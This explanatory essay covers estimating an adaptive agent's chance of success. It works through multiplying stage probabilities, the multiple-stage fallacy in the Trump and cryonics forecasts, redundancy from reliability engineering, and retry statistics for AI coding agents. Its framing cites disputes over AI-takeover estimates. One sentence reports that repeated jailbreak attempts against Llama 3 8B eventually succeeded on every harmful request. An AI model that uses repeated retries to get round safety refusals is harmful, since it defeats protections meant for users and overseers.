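# Estimating an adaptive agent's chance of success when it can retry, replan and change routes

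## Two ways to calculate a chance of success

People often estimate a plan's chance of success by listing everything that has to go right, giving each item a probability and multiplying. This is sound if the plan cannot change once it has begun, but most plans can. A traveller who misses a train takes the next one, and a burglar who finds the door locked tries a window. When an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine that acts toward a goal) can adapt like this, multiplying one list of probabilities will usually give too low an estimate, and the question is by how much. Reliability engineering, the study of how systems fail and how spare parts keep them running, provides some of the mathematics for answering it. Automated planning, psychology and experiments on AI agents provide evidence. People disagree most sharply about estimates of AI takeover, where some forecasters multiply the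 probabilities of the steps in one scenario and their critics reply that a capable system would find another way.

Suppose a courier has until Friday to deliver a parcel to a town across an estuary. The courier must collect the parcel from a warehouse, get it through customs, catch the ferry and find the recipient at home. Each step has a 60% chance of success, so the chance that all four succeed is 0.6^4, or about 13%.

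That answer is right for a courier who gives up at the first setback. A better courier who misses Wednesday's ferry waits for Thursday's or takes the longer route by road. If customs impounds the parcel, the courier may ask the sender for a second one from a depot on the far shore. These options make the delivery less dependent on catching Wednesday's ferry, even though the chance of catching it stays the same.

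A *step* is one thing that a given plan needs to go right, such as catching the ferry. A *route* is a set of steps that together are enough to reach the goal: warehouse, customs, ferry and recipient make up one route, and swapping the ferry for the road gives another. The ferry and the road are *substitutable*, since one can take the place of the other if it fails. Waiting for Thursday's ferry is a *retry*, a further attempt at the same step by the same means. Ringing the sender is *replanning*: the courier chooses the next action afresh from the situation that the failure has left, and may end up on a route that nobody had thought of on Monday. The *union* of several routes or attempts is the event that at least one of them succeeds. Anyone who asks whether the parcel will arrive is asking about a union, whereas 13% is the chance of a single route. (Simply adding up the chances of all the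 routes would be the opposite error, since routes can share steps.)

### What the product measures

Multiplying 0.6 by itself also assumes *independence*, which means that learning the outcome of one step would not change the odds of another, but often it would. For example, a courier may get through customs quickly because the port is quiet that week, which also makes it easier to get a place on the ferry.

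The chain rule of probability allows for this. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given that A has happened. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Apply the same definition to the third step and then the fourth, and the result is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

This calculation does not require the stages to be independent. Multiplying their conditional probabilities is valid for any four events, provided that none of the conditions has probability zero.

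Conditional chances can differ a great deal from unconditional ones. Suppose half of all weeks are quiet and half are busy. Each of the courier's four steps has a 90% chance of success in a quiet week and 30% in a busy one, and the steps are independent within any one week. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying those unconditional chances gives 0.6^4, or 13%. But the true chance that all four succeed is the average of 0.9^4 and 0.3^4, or 33%. The chain rule gives the same total by multiplying 60% for the first step, 75% for the second, 84% for the third and 88% for the fourth, each given that all earlier steps succeeded. These chances rise because each success makes it more likely that the week is quiet. The courier has no second route or second attempt, so the whole rise from 13% to 33% comes from *positive dependence*, the tendency of steps to succeed together and fail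 together.

So the chain rule is safe. What it yields is the chance that every listed step happens, and whether that is also the chance of a delivery is a question about couriers, which probability theory cannot settle. If the list leaves out something necessary, the product can be too high. If the goal does not require every item on the list, the product can be too low. For a list that is enough to reach the goal, the full calculation has two terms:

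P(delivery) = P(all listed steps happen) + P(some listed step fails) × r

Here r is the chance that the courier still delivers the parcel if something on the list goes wrong. With the original independent steps, the sum is 0.13 + 0.87 × r. If r is zero, the answer is 13%, as before. If r is 10%, the answer is 22%, and if r is 25%, it is 35%. Two people who agree on all four 60% figures can therefore differ nearly threefold in their estimates of the chance of delivery, because they disagree about r. They can't work out r from the list of steps, however carefully they estimate each one.

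### The forecast that started the argument

The dispute over this method, at least under its present name, goes back to August 2015, when Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", on Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided a single route to the nomination into six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as an early "Free-for-all", a period of "Heightened scrutiny", the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a "Winnowing" of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an "Endgame" in which party leaders might still try to block the nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 0.5^6, or 0.0156, which Silver reported as 2%.

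By early January 2016, Silver had raised the figure only to 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016), and Trump went on to win. Silver explained that he had made the early estimates without a statistical model, acting like a pundit and attaching numbers to his guesses, according to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*

A single upset is weak evidence against a 2% forecast, because events with a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a better test in March 2016. By then, Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's figures implied a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of passing the last two. The odds on prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, implied a 74% chance.

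The comparison is evidence against the 50% that Silver gave each of the late stages, assuming Trump had already survived the early ones. It doesn't prove that 2% was too low in August. Even if Trump's chance of passing both of the last two stages should have been 74%, Silver's total would still have been right if the chance at each of the first four was about 38%. Yudkowsky granted that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. The market price was also an opinion, though a better informed one.

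### Three faults under one name

In what Yudkowsky called the "multiple-stage fallacy", someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, assigns each a probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a small number. His term covers three separate faults, which need different remedies.

The first problem is weak conditioning, which Yudkowsky thought the most important. A forecaster estimating the chance of a late stage has to assume that all the earlier stages succeeded, and ask what the world would then be like. In August 2015, this meant imagining that Trump had won state after state, and revising one's whole view of Republican voters to fit. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined Trump as he stood in August trying to win delegates the following spring. Knowing the chain rule does little to prevent this mistake, because people revise their beliefs less for an imagined surprise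 than for a real one.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, reached a similar diagnosis, arguing that whatever helps a candidate win one stage tends to help with the next, and that winning brings momentum. They also tested the reasoning for consistency by applying it to all 17 original candidates, each of whom had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates. If each has a 2% chance, the whole field has only about a one-in-three chance of producing a nominee, although somebody has to win. So 50% a stage cannot be a neutral starting point for every candidate, and Trump was leading the polls. The test does not show what his chance was, since the candidates need not have been equal.

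Another fault is that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so each extra stage lowers the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage cannot go above 33% for a plan with five stages, 11% for ten or about 1% for twenty. A sceptic with a motive can therefore keep lowering the estimate by dividing the plan into more stages. Yudkowsky noted that the market's 74% must have meant something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then surviving the convention, figures that would have sounded rash to anyone who had read about overconfidence.

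Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that every probability in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier stages going well. He agreed that forecasters have to guard against middling probabilities, and suggested checking them for contradictions. For example, someone who gives 50% to a war, and also 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China, has contradicted themselves unless the two wars would only ever happen together. The first version of the cryonics estimate had a similar fault. Its several categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, which a later version cut.

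Jefftk also defended the method in general, arguing that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass from each stage to the next, and that this works better than guessing the final rate outright. The comparison is partly fair, but a business can measure each rate among people who have passed the previous stage, so its figures are conditional without anyone having to imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Nobody can do that for a single nomination. In a comment on Yudkowsky's statement, one veteran of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time. This is only an anecdote, but the two examples of failure are also a small sample. The dispute has continued for a decade since the election. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research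 Institute, has brought all three charges against a five-stage estimate of the risk from AI, although its author had insisted that each stage was conditional on the ones before.

### Neglected alternatives

The remaining fault, and the one that matters for an adaptive agent, is overlooking other ways to reach a stage or the goal. Unlike the others, it remains even when every probability in the product is accurate. A forecaster could condition correctly on every earlier success, assign 99% wherever it is warranted, and still underestimate the courier's chance of success, because the product leaves out what happens after a missed ferry. Correcting this requires estimating r.

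Accounts differ on whether this fault contributed to Silver's 2%. Yudkowsky originally wrote that alternatives do not appear to have played a critical role. Arbital cites the Trump case as an example of the fault, on the ground that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in the sixth. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam object more broadly that Silver's assumption that losing any one stage would be fatal is poorly justified.

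The convention fight is a doubtful example. One can say equally well that the nomination did not require a sixth stage, or that it did and a candidate with a majority of delegates was almost certain to pass it. The second reading is closer to Scientific American's and makes the example a case of weak conditioning. Either way, removing the last 50% doubles the product from 1.6% to 3.1%, which leaves most of the gap to any plausible figure unexplained.

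Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam's objection is closer to a point about true alternatives, because a candidate who can lose a stage and still be nominated has more than one route. Trump lost Iowa to Ted Cruz but won New Hampshire, and nobody counted the third stage as failed. However, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also call dependence between the stages the real problem. The Trump case is good evidence that people adjust too little for success in earlier stages when they estimate later ones, but it is rather poor evidence of how much error comes from ignoring alternative routes.

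For cryonics, by contrast, jefftk had looked for other routes and rejected them. The estimate assumed that revival would come from scanning the preserved brain and simulating it on a computer. Physical revival was possible in principle, but the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are toxic, and jefftk put its chance below 0.1%. The other suggestions seemed even less likely. If that is right, r is close to zero and the product needs almost no correction for alternatives. A critic who thinks the correction should be large has to name a route and argue that it has an appreciable chance of working after the main one has failed.

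## Alternatives for one step and for the whole plan

Estimating r, the courier's chance of delivering the parcel after something on the list has gone wrong, requires knowing which failures the courier can work around. A courier who misses the ferry can still deliver by road if it is open, but no change of transport helps if nobody is home to take the parcel. Reliability engineers show this kind of information in a block diagram, where each block is a component and the system works if a path of working blocks connects the left edge to the right. A plan can be drawn the same way, with steps in place of components.

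Steps are in *series* if all of them have to succeed, and in *parallel* if any one of them is enough. When the steps are independent, a series's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. A parallel group fails only if every step fails, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the chances of failure. If a ferry and a road each have a 60% chance of getting the courier across the estuary, the chance of crossing is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%.

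Most plans combine the two arrangements, and Huseby and Dahl show in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications* that two kinds of list can describe any such combination. A *minimal path set* is a route to the goal with no unnecessary steps. A *minimal cut set* is a set of steps, again with none unnecessary, whose joint failure blocks every route. The courier reaches the goal if every step in at least one path set succeeds or, equivalently, if at least one step in every cut set succeeds.

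These lists give a lower and an upper bound on the chance of reaching the goal. It is at least the chance that any given route succeeds, and at most the chance that at least one member of any given cut set succeeds. Both bounds hold however the steps depend on one another. They are useful because exact calculation is NP-hard in general, as Huseby and Dahl note, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of components.

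### A spare plan or spare parts

Suppose the sender gives the courier a complete second plan, with another copy of the parcel at another depot, a different customs post, the road instead of the ferry, and a neighbour who can sign instead of the recipient. Each of the eight steps has an independent 60% chance of success. If the courier has to follow one plan or the other from start to finish, each plan has a 0.1296 chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.1296)^2, or 24%.

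If the courier can mix the plans, the first parcel could, say, go through the second customs post and then on by ferry to the neighbour. The courier still has the same eight options as before, but each stage now has two alternatives and an 84% chance of success, so the whole delivery has a chance of 0.84^4, or about 50%.

The difference comes from the cut sets. With two separate plans, one failure in each is enough to stop the delivery, such as a missed ferry in one and an absent neighbour in the other, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. With free mixing, only 4 pairs stop it, because both failures have to occur at the same stage. The gap widens as plans get longer. A plan with ten steps, each 60% likely to succeed, has a 0.6% chance of success. A second complete plan raises this to 1.2%, and a second option at every step raises it to 17%.

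The general result in reliability theory is that duplicating every component makes a system at least as reliable as duplicating the whole. Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu (2026), in *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level*, call this the BP principle, after Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan. Huseby and Dahl prove it by supposing that one of the two complete systems works. With the same successes and failures, the system with duplicated components has all of that system's working parts and some extra ones. Extra parts cannot make it worse, so it works too. It can also work when neither complete system does, as the courier's case shows. If every component matters, the two methods are always equally reliable only when the original components are all in parallel.

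The proof considers each pattern of outcomes separately, so the ranking holds even without independence, provided that the same pattern would occur under either arrangement, although the figures of 24% and 50% do assume independence. The proof also assumes that an extra option does no harm. That assumption is safer for machine parts than for plans, where a failed attempt may alert an opponent.

For a whole plan, the condition that is hard to meet is that any alternative for one step can be combined with any alternative for the others. Often this is only partly true. Suppose a plan has two steps, collecting a parcel and crossing an estuary, and one depot is by the ferry port while the other is beside the road. If each option for each step has a 60% chance of success, the plan has a 59% chance when each depot can be used only with its nearby crossing, and 71% when either depot can be used with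 either crossing. If switching between them depends on a van that is available 60% of the time, the chance is 0.6 × 71% + 0.4 × 59%, or 66%. Huseby and Dahl condition on one component at a time in this way to break complicated networks into simple ones.

Spacecraft engineers face the same choice. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Redundancy Verification Analysis* (1997) compares independent strings of equipment, each able to carry out the mission alone, with "cross-strapping", connections that let a craft combine working parts from different strings. Separate strings make testing and reliability calculations easy, but they often give too little protection on a long mission where more than one failure is likely. Cross-strapping gives more protection but is harder to test, and the connections can become a weak point. In a simplified version of the clock circuit on Mars Global Surveyor, each of two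 boards could use its own signal or the other's. Without the resistors the designers added, a fault in the chip that chose between the signals could have spoiled both. A courier who needs the same dispatcher to approve every change of plan has a similar weak point.

### The step with no alternative

If the neighbour is not allowed to sign, the recipient has to be at home. The other three stages keep their two alternatives, but the chance of delivery falls from 50% to 0.6 × 0.84^3, or 36%. The recipient's presence is a *bottleneck*, a step that every route needs (equivalently, a cut set with a single member). More ferries, roads and depots will bring the chance of delivery closer to 60% but never above it. This cap holds even if the stages are not independent, because delivery requires the recipient to be at home and so cannot be more likely than that.

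So it matters a great deal where the alternatives are. Adding a third option at each of the other three stages raises the chance from 36% to 49%, while adding just one option, by letting the neighbour sign, raises it from 36% to 50%. But how much a bottleneck matters depends on how likely it is to fail, and a recipient who is at home 99% of the time would hardly lower the estimate.

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist gwern compares two proposed ways of producing human genomes optimised for chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would require turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and gwern thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for this. Genome synthesis, which assembles the DNA from scratch, can draw on many competing methods, so gwern bets on it even though embryo selection had a considerable head start. The bet depends on a judgement about biology,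 that the cell conversion has no alternative, and the network only shows why that judgement matters so much.

### Adding routes in order

The calculations so far have mostly assumed independence. A formula that holds without it takes the routes one after another and asks of each what it adds when all the earlier ones have failed:

P(at least one route succeeds) = P(first succeeds) + P(first fails) × P(second succeeds | first failed) + P(first and second fail) × P(third succeeds | first and second failed) + …

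Each term covers only cases that the earlier terms missed, so the sum never includes the same success twice. (If some set of failures is impossible, the sum simply stops there.) For the courier's two separate plans it gives 0.1296 + 0.8704 × 0.1296, or 24% again. Everything after the first term equals the chance that the first route fails multiplied by r, so each arrangement implies a value of r:

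| What the courier has | Chance of delivery | r |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 13% | 0% |
| A second complete plan, no mixing | 24% | 13% |
| A second option at every stage but one | 36% | 26% |
| A second option at every stage | 50% | 42% |

The conditional chances are where the work lies. In the earlier example of quiet and busy weeks, one complete route had a 33% chance. If a second plan runs in the same week, its chance given that the first has failed is only 17%, because the failure suggests that the week is busy. The total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17, or 45%. (Treating the two plans as independent would give 55%.)

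### What counts as a substitute

An alternative has to be real before it goes into the formula. A forecaster can check this by asking whether the goal needs the original step, whether the alternative would still work after the failure that makes it necessary, and whether enough time and money would be left to use it.

Forecasters often describe a step by the usual means of achieving it, and so turn one option into a requirement. A delivery across an estuary, for example, requires crossing the estuary but not catching a ferry. Gwern gives the example of a critic of the Wright brothers, who could have shown correctly that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, though this had no bearing on whether people would fly. Gwern advises breaking a technology down by function and counting the ways to perform each one. The same check can change a number in an existing estimate. *Breaking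 Down Cryonics Probabilities* (jefftk, 2011), the first version of the cryonics estimate, initially gave a 40% chance that the storage company would make a mistake and let the body thaw. Kaufman cut this to 5% after a reader pointed out that frozen bodies warm up slowly, so the company can keep them frozen without operating perfectly.

The failure that rules out the first choice may also rule out the alternative. If the courier's car breaks down on the way to the ferry, the road is no longer an option either. Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Redundancy Switching Analysis* (1995) reports numerous systems with a backup that could not take over when the main path failed, and estimates the chance that an initial design lacks independence at about 10%. One such defect can leave a system with no usable backup. To find these defects, engineers consider each credible part failure in turn and check that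 it would neither damage the other unit nor disturb the switch to it. A forecaster can do the same by specifying how the first route fails and then asking which options remain. For example, the road is still open if the ferry is full, but it may not be if a storm has closed the coast.

An agent can run out of time or money to use an alternative that is still intact. Suppose the road has a 60% chance if the courier sets out on Wednesday but only 20% if the courier first waits for a ferry that does not come. Crossing the estuary then has a chance of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%, instead of 84%, and the chance of delivery with two options at every stage falls from 50% to 40%. Trying the alternatives at the same time avoids the delay but costs more. In what Modok and colleagues call "active redundancy", the spare runs alongside the original from the start. Engineers use it where a system cannot tolerate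 a pause between failure and recovery. Gwern cites the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which pursued several difficult methods in parallel and needed only one to work. Both succeeded with "money no object", in Gwern's words. They show what parallel routes can do for an agent with vast resources, but they are weak evidence of how often such an approach is enough.

### Kaufman's reply on cryonics

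It is hard to justify correcting a low product of probabilities upwards for cryonics, because Kaufman wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that he had already considered other routes and found "no significant alternative paths".

Some of the original steps are not necessary for success. *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (Kaufman, 2011) put the odds of success at 1 in 567. Its table included a 1% chance that the chosen company would be out of capacity and a 30% chance that it would go out of business while at least one competitor survived. A commenter called the capacity step a false conjunction, since cryonics companies had taken over each other's patients before, and Kaufman agreed that the step would probably have to be removed. Gwern makes the same objection to such estimates, because patients can stay frozen after their company goes bankrupt and a regrown body is not the only good outcome.

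The objection is sound, but correcting for it changes the estimate only a little. Deleting both steps, which is more than the critics asked for, improves the odds from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 390. That is still well below the odds of about 1 in 33 at which Kaufman was willing to sign up.

A forecaster can also include the alternatives in the probability of each step. In *Cryonics Chances*, a set of polls, the economist Robin Hanson asked for the chance that "your cryonics org, plus other successor orgs" would keep the patient frozen for long enough. In his later version, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (jefftk, 2012), Kaufman similarly asked for the chance that each problem would occur *and* prevent revival, so the first company's bankruptcy doesn't count if another company takes the patient. If people answer such questions literally, their figures already include the alternatives and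 need no correction for them. But people may not think of the alternatives when they answer.

The remaining alternative is physical revival, which Kaufman put at under 0.1%. That figure seems to cover only the last part of the route, because Kaufman's reason for it is the toxicity of the protective chemicals. A patient would first have to be frozen and kept frozen, which has about a 3% chance in the 2011 table. On that reading, physical revival adds at most 0.003 percentage points, compared with the 2012 estimate of 1 in 1,500, or 0.07%, for the main route, revival as a computer simulation, and Kaufman was right to leave it out. The omission would matter if the 0.1% covered the whole physical route, from signing up to waking, because physical revival could then be more likely than the main route.

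Both ways of reviving someone fail if the freezing has destroyed the person's memories and character. Gwern accepts this too, and says that showing such a loss would be a valid disproof of cryonics. In 2012 Kaufman gave a 95% chance that the current process, even perfectly executed, does not preserve enough, which limits the overall estimate to at most 5%. Kaufman had been more hopeful until a neuroscientist argued in a comment that details of the connections between brain cells are lost for good once the cell membranes there distort. Five acquaintances who answered the same questions gave this step between a 0% and 60% chance of failure, and their overall odds ranged from about 1 in 44 to better than even. The disagreement over this step matters much more than the one over alternatives. If Kaufman had accepted the most optimistic answer, that preservation is certain to be good enough, and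 changed nothing else, the estimate would have risen from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 75. This is still lower than 1 in 33, so the other steps also keep the estimate low.

Kaufman's wording may make the bottleneck look narrower than it is, because "the current process" is only one way to preserve a brain. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists about another method, which fixes the tissue with aldehydes before cooling it. The median answer was a 41% chance that a brain successfully preserved this way would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories in theory. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. The question also assumed ideal conditions and asked about only some memories, which is much less than a person would want back. Fewer than one in eight of the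 invited scientists took part. Still, a reader who took 41% as the chance for this step would have a ceiling eight times as high as Kaufman's.

A patient benefits from a higher ceiling only if they stay frozen long enough. The median respondent expected the first successful emulation of a human brain around 2125, so someone frozen today would need about a century of uninterrupted storage. Over that time, the chance that one company will take over another's patients may matter more than it did in the 2011 table.

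## Trying the same step again

When a step has no substitute, an agent can often still retry it. Independent attempts are like the members of a parallel group, which fails only if all of them fail. For n attempts that each have a chance p of success:

P(at least one of n attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the courier has a 60% chance of catching a ferry, this gives 84% for two attempts and 94% for three. A courier who can retry each of the four steps once therefore has a 50% chance of delivery, the same as one with a second option at every stage. Even a low chance of success grows quickly with repeated attempts. A step that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty.

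Putting the agent's average success rate into this formula usually gives too high an answer, because whatever made the first attempt fail may still be there for the second.

### Why one failure lowers the next chance

Suppose half of all recipients have moved away, and the other half are at home 60% of the time when the courier visits. A single visit has an average chance of success of 30%. For five visits on five different days, the formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The true figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or 49%, and no number of visits can raise it above 50%.

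In 100 such deliveries, the first call finds 30 recipients and misses 70, of whom 50 have moved and 20 are merely out. After one failed call, the courier therefore has a 20 in 70 chance of being at the right address, and the next call has a 0.29 × 0.6, or 17%, chance of success. That chance falls to 8% after two failures and 1.5% after four. Recipients who still live there are at home 60% of the time on every call, so the calls are independent for any given recipient, but they are dependent for a courier who doesn't know whether the recipient has moved. A forecaster is usually in the same position as the courier.

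The error grows when a plan has several such steps. If there are four, each with a separate hidden cause, and the agent gets five attempts at each, the formula gives 0.83^4, or 48%. The true chance is 0.49^4, or 6%.

When p varies from case to case and attempts are independent within each case, the chance that all n attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)^n across the cases. For two or more attempts, using the average p in the formula instead underestimates this chance unless p is the same in every case. This follows from *Jensen's inequality*, because the graph of (1 − p)^n against p curves upwards, and the average height of points on such a curve is never below the curve's height at the average p. With two attempts, the gap equals the variance of p. In the example the variance is 0.09, so two calls have a 42% chance of success, not the 51% obtained from the average p.

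The *intraclass correlation* measures how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same task are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than the outcomes of attempts at different tasks, and 1 when they are always the same. If the average chance of success is p and the correlation is ρ, the chance of success after one failure is p × (1 − ρ). The recipients have a correlation of 0.43, which gives 17% again. The correlation can be much higher for AI agents that repair software. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found values from 0.71 to 0.82 in 147,002 recorded runs. At 0.8, an agent that solves half of its tasks would have only a 10% chance of solving one that it had just failed.

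### What coding agents gain from retries

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. Researchers can give it the same task many times from the same starting point. In *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer*, Applis, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran two agents, their own USEagent and the general-purpose OpenHands, on USEbench, a mixture of 1,271 programming and testing tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested agents using more recent models, giving them four attempts to find and repair security flaws in each of 250 programs.

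| Agent | Tasks | Success in one attempt | Attempts | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | USEbench | 33.3% | 5 | 87% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | USEbench | 26.8% | 5 | 79% | 44.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 99% | 76.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Security repairs | 64.2% | 4 | 98% | 72.8% |
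| Claude Opus 5.5 | Security repairs | 67.1% | 4 | 99% | 79.2% |

Retries help every agent in the table, but every agent falls far short of the formula. The USEbench comparison is the roughest, because the five-attempt figures come from a random sample of 295 tasks and the one-attempt figures from all 1,271. A sample of that size could be off by about six percentage points, but USEagent falls 37 points short of the formula. On the SWE-bench Verified part of USEbench, USEagent's success rate rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 66.7% with five, while the formula gives 95%.

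Some of the gap on USEbench arises because it mixes easy and hard kinds of task. USEagent solved 46% of the software issues at the first attempt but only 6% of the tasks that asked it to write a missing piece of code. Applying the formula to each of the five kinds separately and averaging the results lowers the prediction for USEagent from 87% to 78%. That is still well above 49.5%, so most of the gap must come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same kind. A forecaster who sorts tasks into sensible categories and uses a separate success rate for each will still overestimate how much retries help.

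A retry could change the outcome on relatively few of the security repair tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, failed all four on 52, and had mixed results on the other 66. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 44, so it gained less from extra attempts even though its success rate on the first attempt was similar. Some failures were refusals by a model's safety filter, which can persist from one attempt to the next.

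Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, measured the drop after a single failure directly. Their agent, using the small model gpt-5.4-mini, fixed bugs in 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60%. After each failure, they restored the original files and reran the agent with the same instructions, and it succeeded 29.8% of the time. The overall success rate within two attempts was therefore about 72%, compared with 84% from the formula. With the larger gpt-5.4, the success rate fell from 81% on first attempts to 43.5% on retries.

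The chance of success can keep falling with each retry. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that develop software partly by looking at the screen, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 6 of the remaining 18 on the second, and 1 of the remaining 12 on the third. These numbers are small, but the second attempt did nearly as well as the formula would suggest, and the third did much worse.

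### Hundreds of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. The paper also shows that a weak model could overtake a stronger one with enough attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues, the weak model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system solved 43%. By the retry formula, the weak model should have solved 58% after only five attempts, but it solved about 30%.

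Those models are long out of date, but their results were puzzling. On any one task, each further attempt should multiply the chance that all attempts so far have failed by 1 − p, so that chance should shrink exponentially. Across a whole set of tasks, the failure rate fell far more slowly, roughly following a *power law*, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts failures by the same proportion.

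Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked individual problems and found the exponential decline on each. The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. If f(p) describes how common each success chance p is among the tasks, then:

average success after k attempts = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For example, if p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the integral equals 1/(k + 1), so half the tasks remain unsolved after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99. If every task had a 50% chance instead, only 0.2% would remain after nine. Because the easy tasks tend to be solved first, the remaining tasks are increasingly hard ones. After k failures, the next attempt has a 1/(k + 2) chance of success, which is 33% after one failure and 9% after nine.

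Schaeffer and colleagues prove that how fast the unsolved share falls in the long run depends on how common nearly impossible tasks are. If f(p) behaves like p^(b − 1) for very small p, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse holds too. (They state the law for minus the logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the unsolved share when that share is small.) The example above has b = 1, so doubling the attempts halves the failures. With b = 0.3, halving them takes about ten times as many attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law in much the same way, starting from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for describing a spread of probabilities.

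The explanation also accounts for an exception. In experiments on tricking AI models into answering harmful requests, the average failure rate against Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Every request in the test eventually succeeded, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the decline.

According to *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026), language models usually have an exponent below 1. The average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is then infinite, because the hardest tasks need so many attempts, even though most tasks may need only a few. An agent that keeps retrying each task until it succeeds can use almost its entire budget on one of the hardest tasks.

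It is hard to tell from a few attempts whether a task is impossible or merely very hard. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a run of failures does not make the true chance of success zero. A task with a 1% chance per attempt will yield no success in 20 attempts 82% of the time, yet 500 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Treating such a task as impossible hardly affects the estimate for an agent that can try five times, but can make it far too low for one that can try thousands of times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared extrapolations from small samples with the results of 10,000 attempts, and found that one earlier method for fitting the spread of difficulty consistently underestimated success over large numbers of attempts.

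### When a failed attempt harms the next one

So far, a failure has only been a sign that the task is hard. It could also make the next attempt worse. A language model that retries with its earlier mistakes still in its *context*, the text it works from, may repeat them or build on them. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a simple formula for this. The first attempt has a chance p0 of success. Every later attempt has a lower chance p1, because a failure has contaminated the context. For K attempts:

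P(at least one success) = p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)]

The first term is the probability of succeeding on the first attempt. The second is the probability of failing the first attempt and then succeeding at least once in the remaining K − 1. If p1 equals p0, the expression reduces to the ordinary retry formula. It is mathematically correct and convenient for describing any agent whose chance of success falls once, after the first failure, and then stays constant.

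Yang's evidence that contamination causes the fall is much weaker. It comes from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which gives the success rate of the company's coding agent as 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. The ordinary formula gives 98.6% for three. Yang reports that the contamination model matches the data to within 0.001 when p1 is 11.3%. But Yang calculated the 11.3% from the 81.2% result using that model, so the match was guaranteed. Yang could have matched any three-attempt rate from 76.1% to 98.6% just as closely by choosing a different p1.

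Differences in task difficulty can produce the same two numbers without any contamination. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the issues and has a 93.7% chance on each attempt at the rest. It will solve 76.1% of all issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang attributes the larger gaps for USEagent and OpenHands to task difficulty because those agents started afresh each time. Verdent describes its test as "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and does not state whether the agent could see its earlier failures.

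With ten attempts, the contamination model gives 92%, while the difficulty model stays at 81%. Yang also calculates that clearing the context before each retry would let the agent solve 21% more issues with the same three attempts. If difficulty is the whole explanation, clearing the context would not help.

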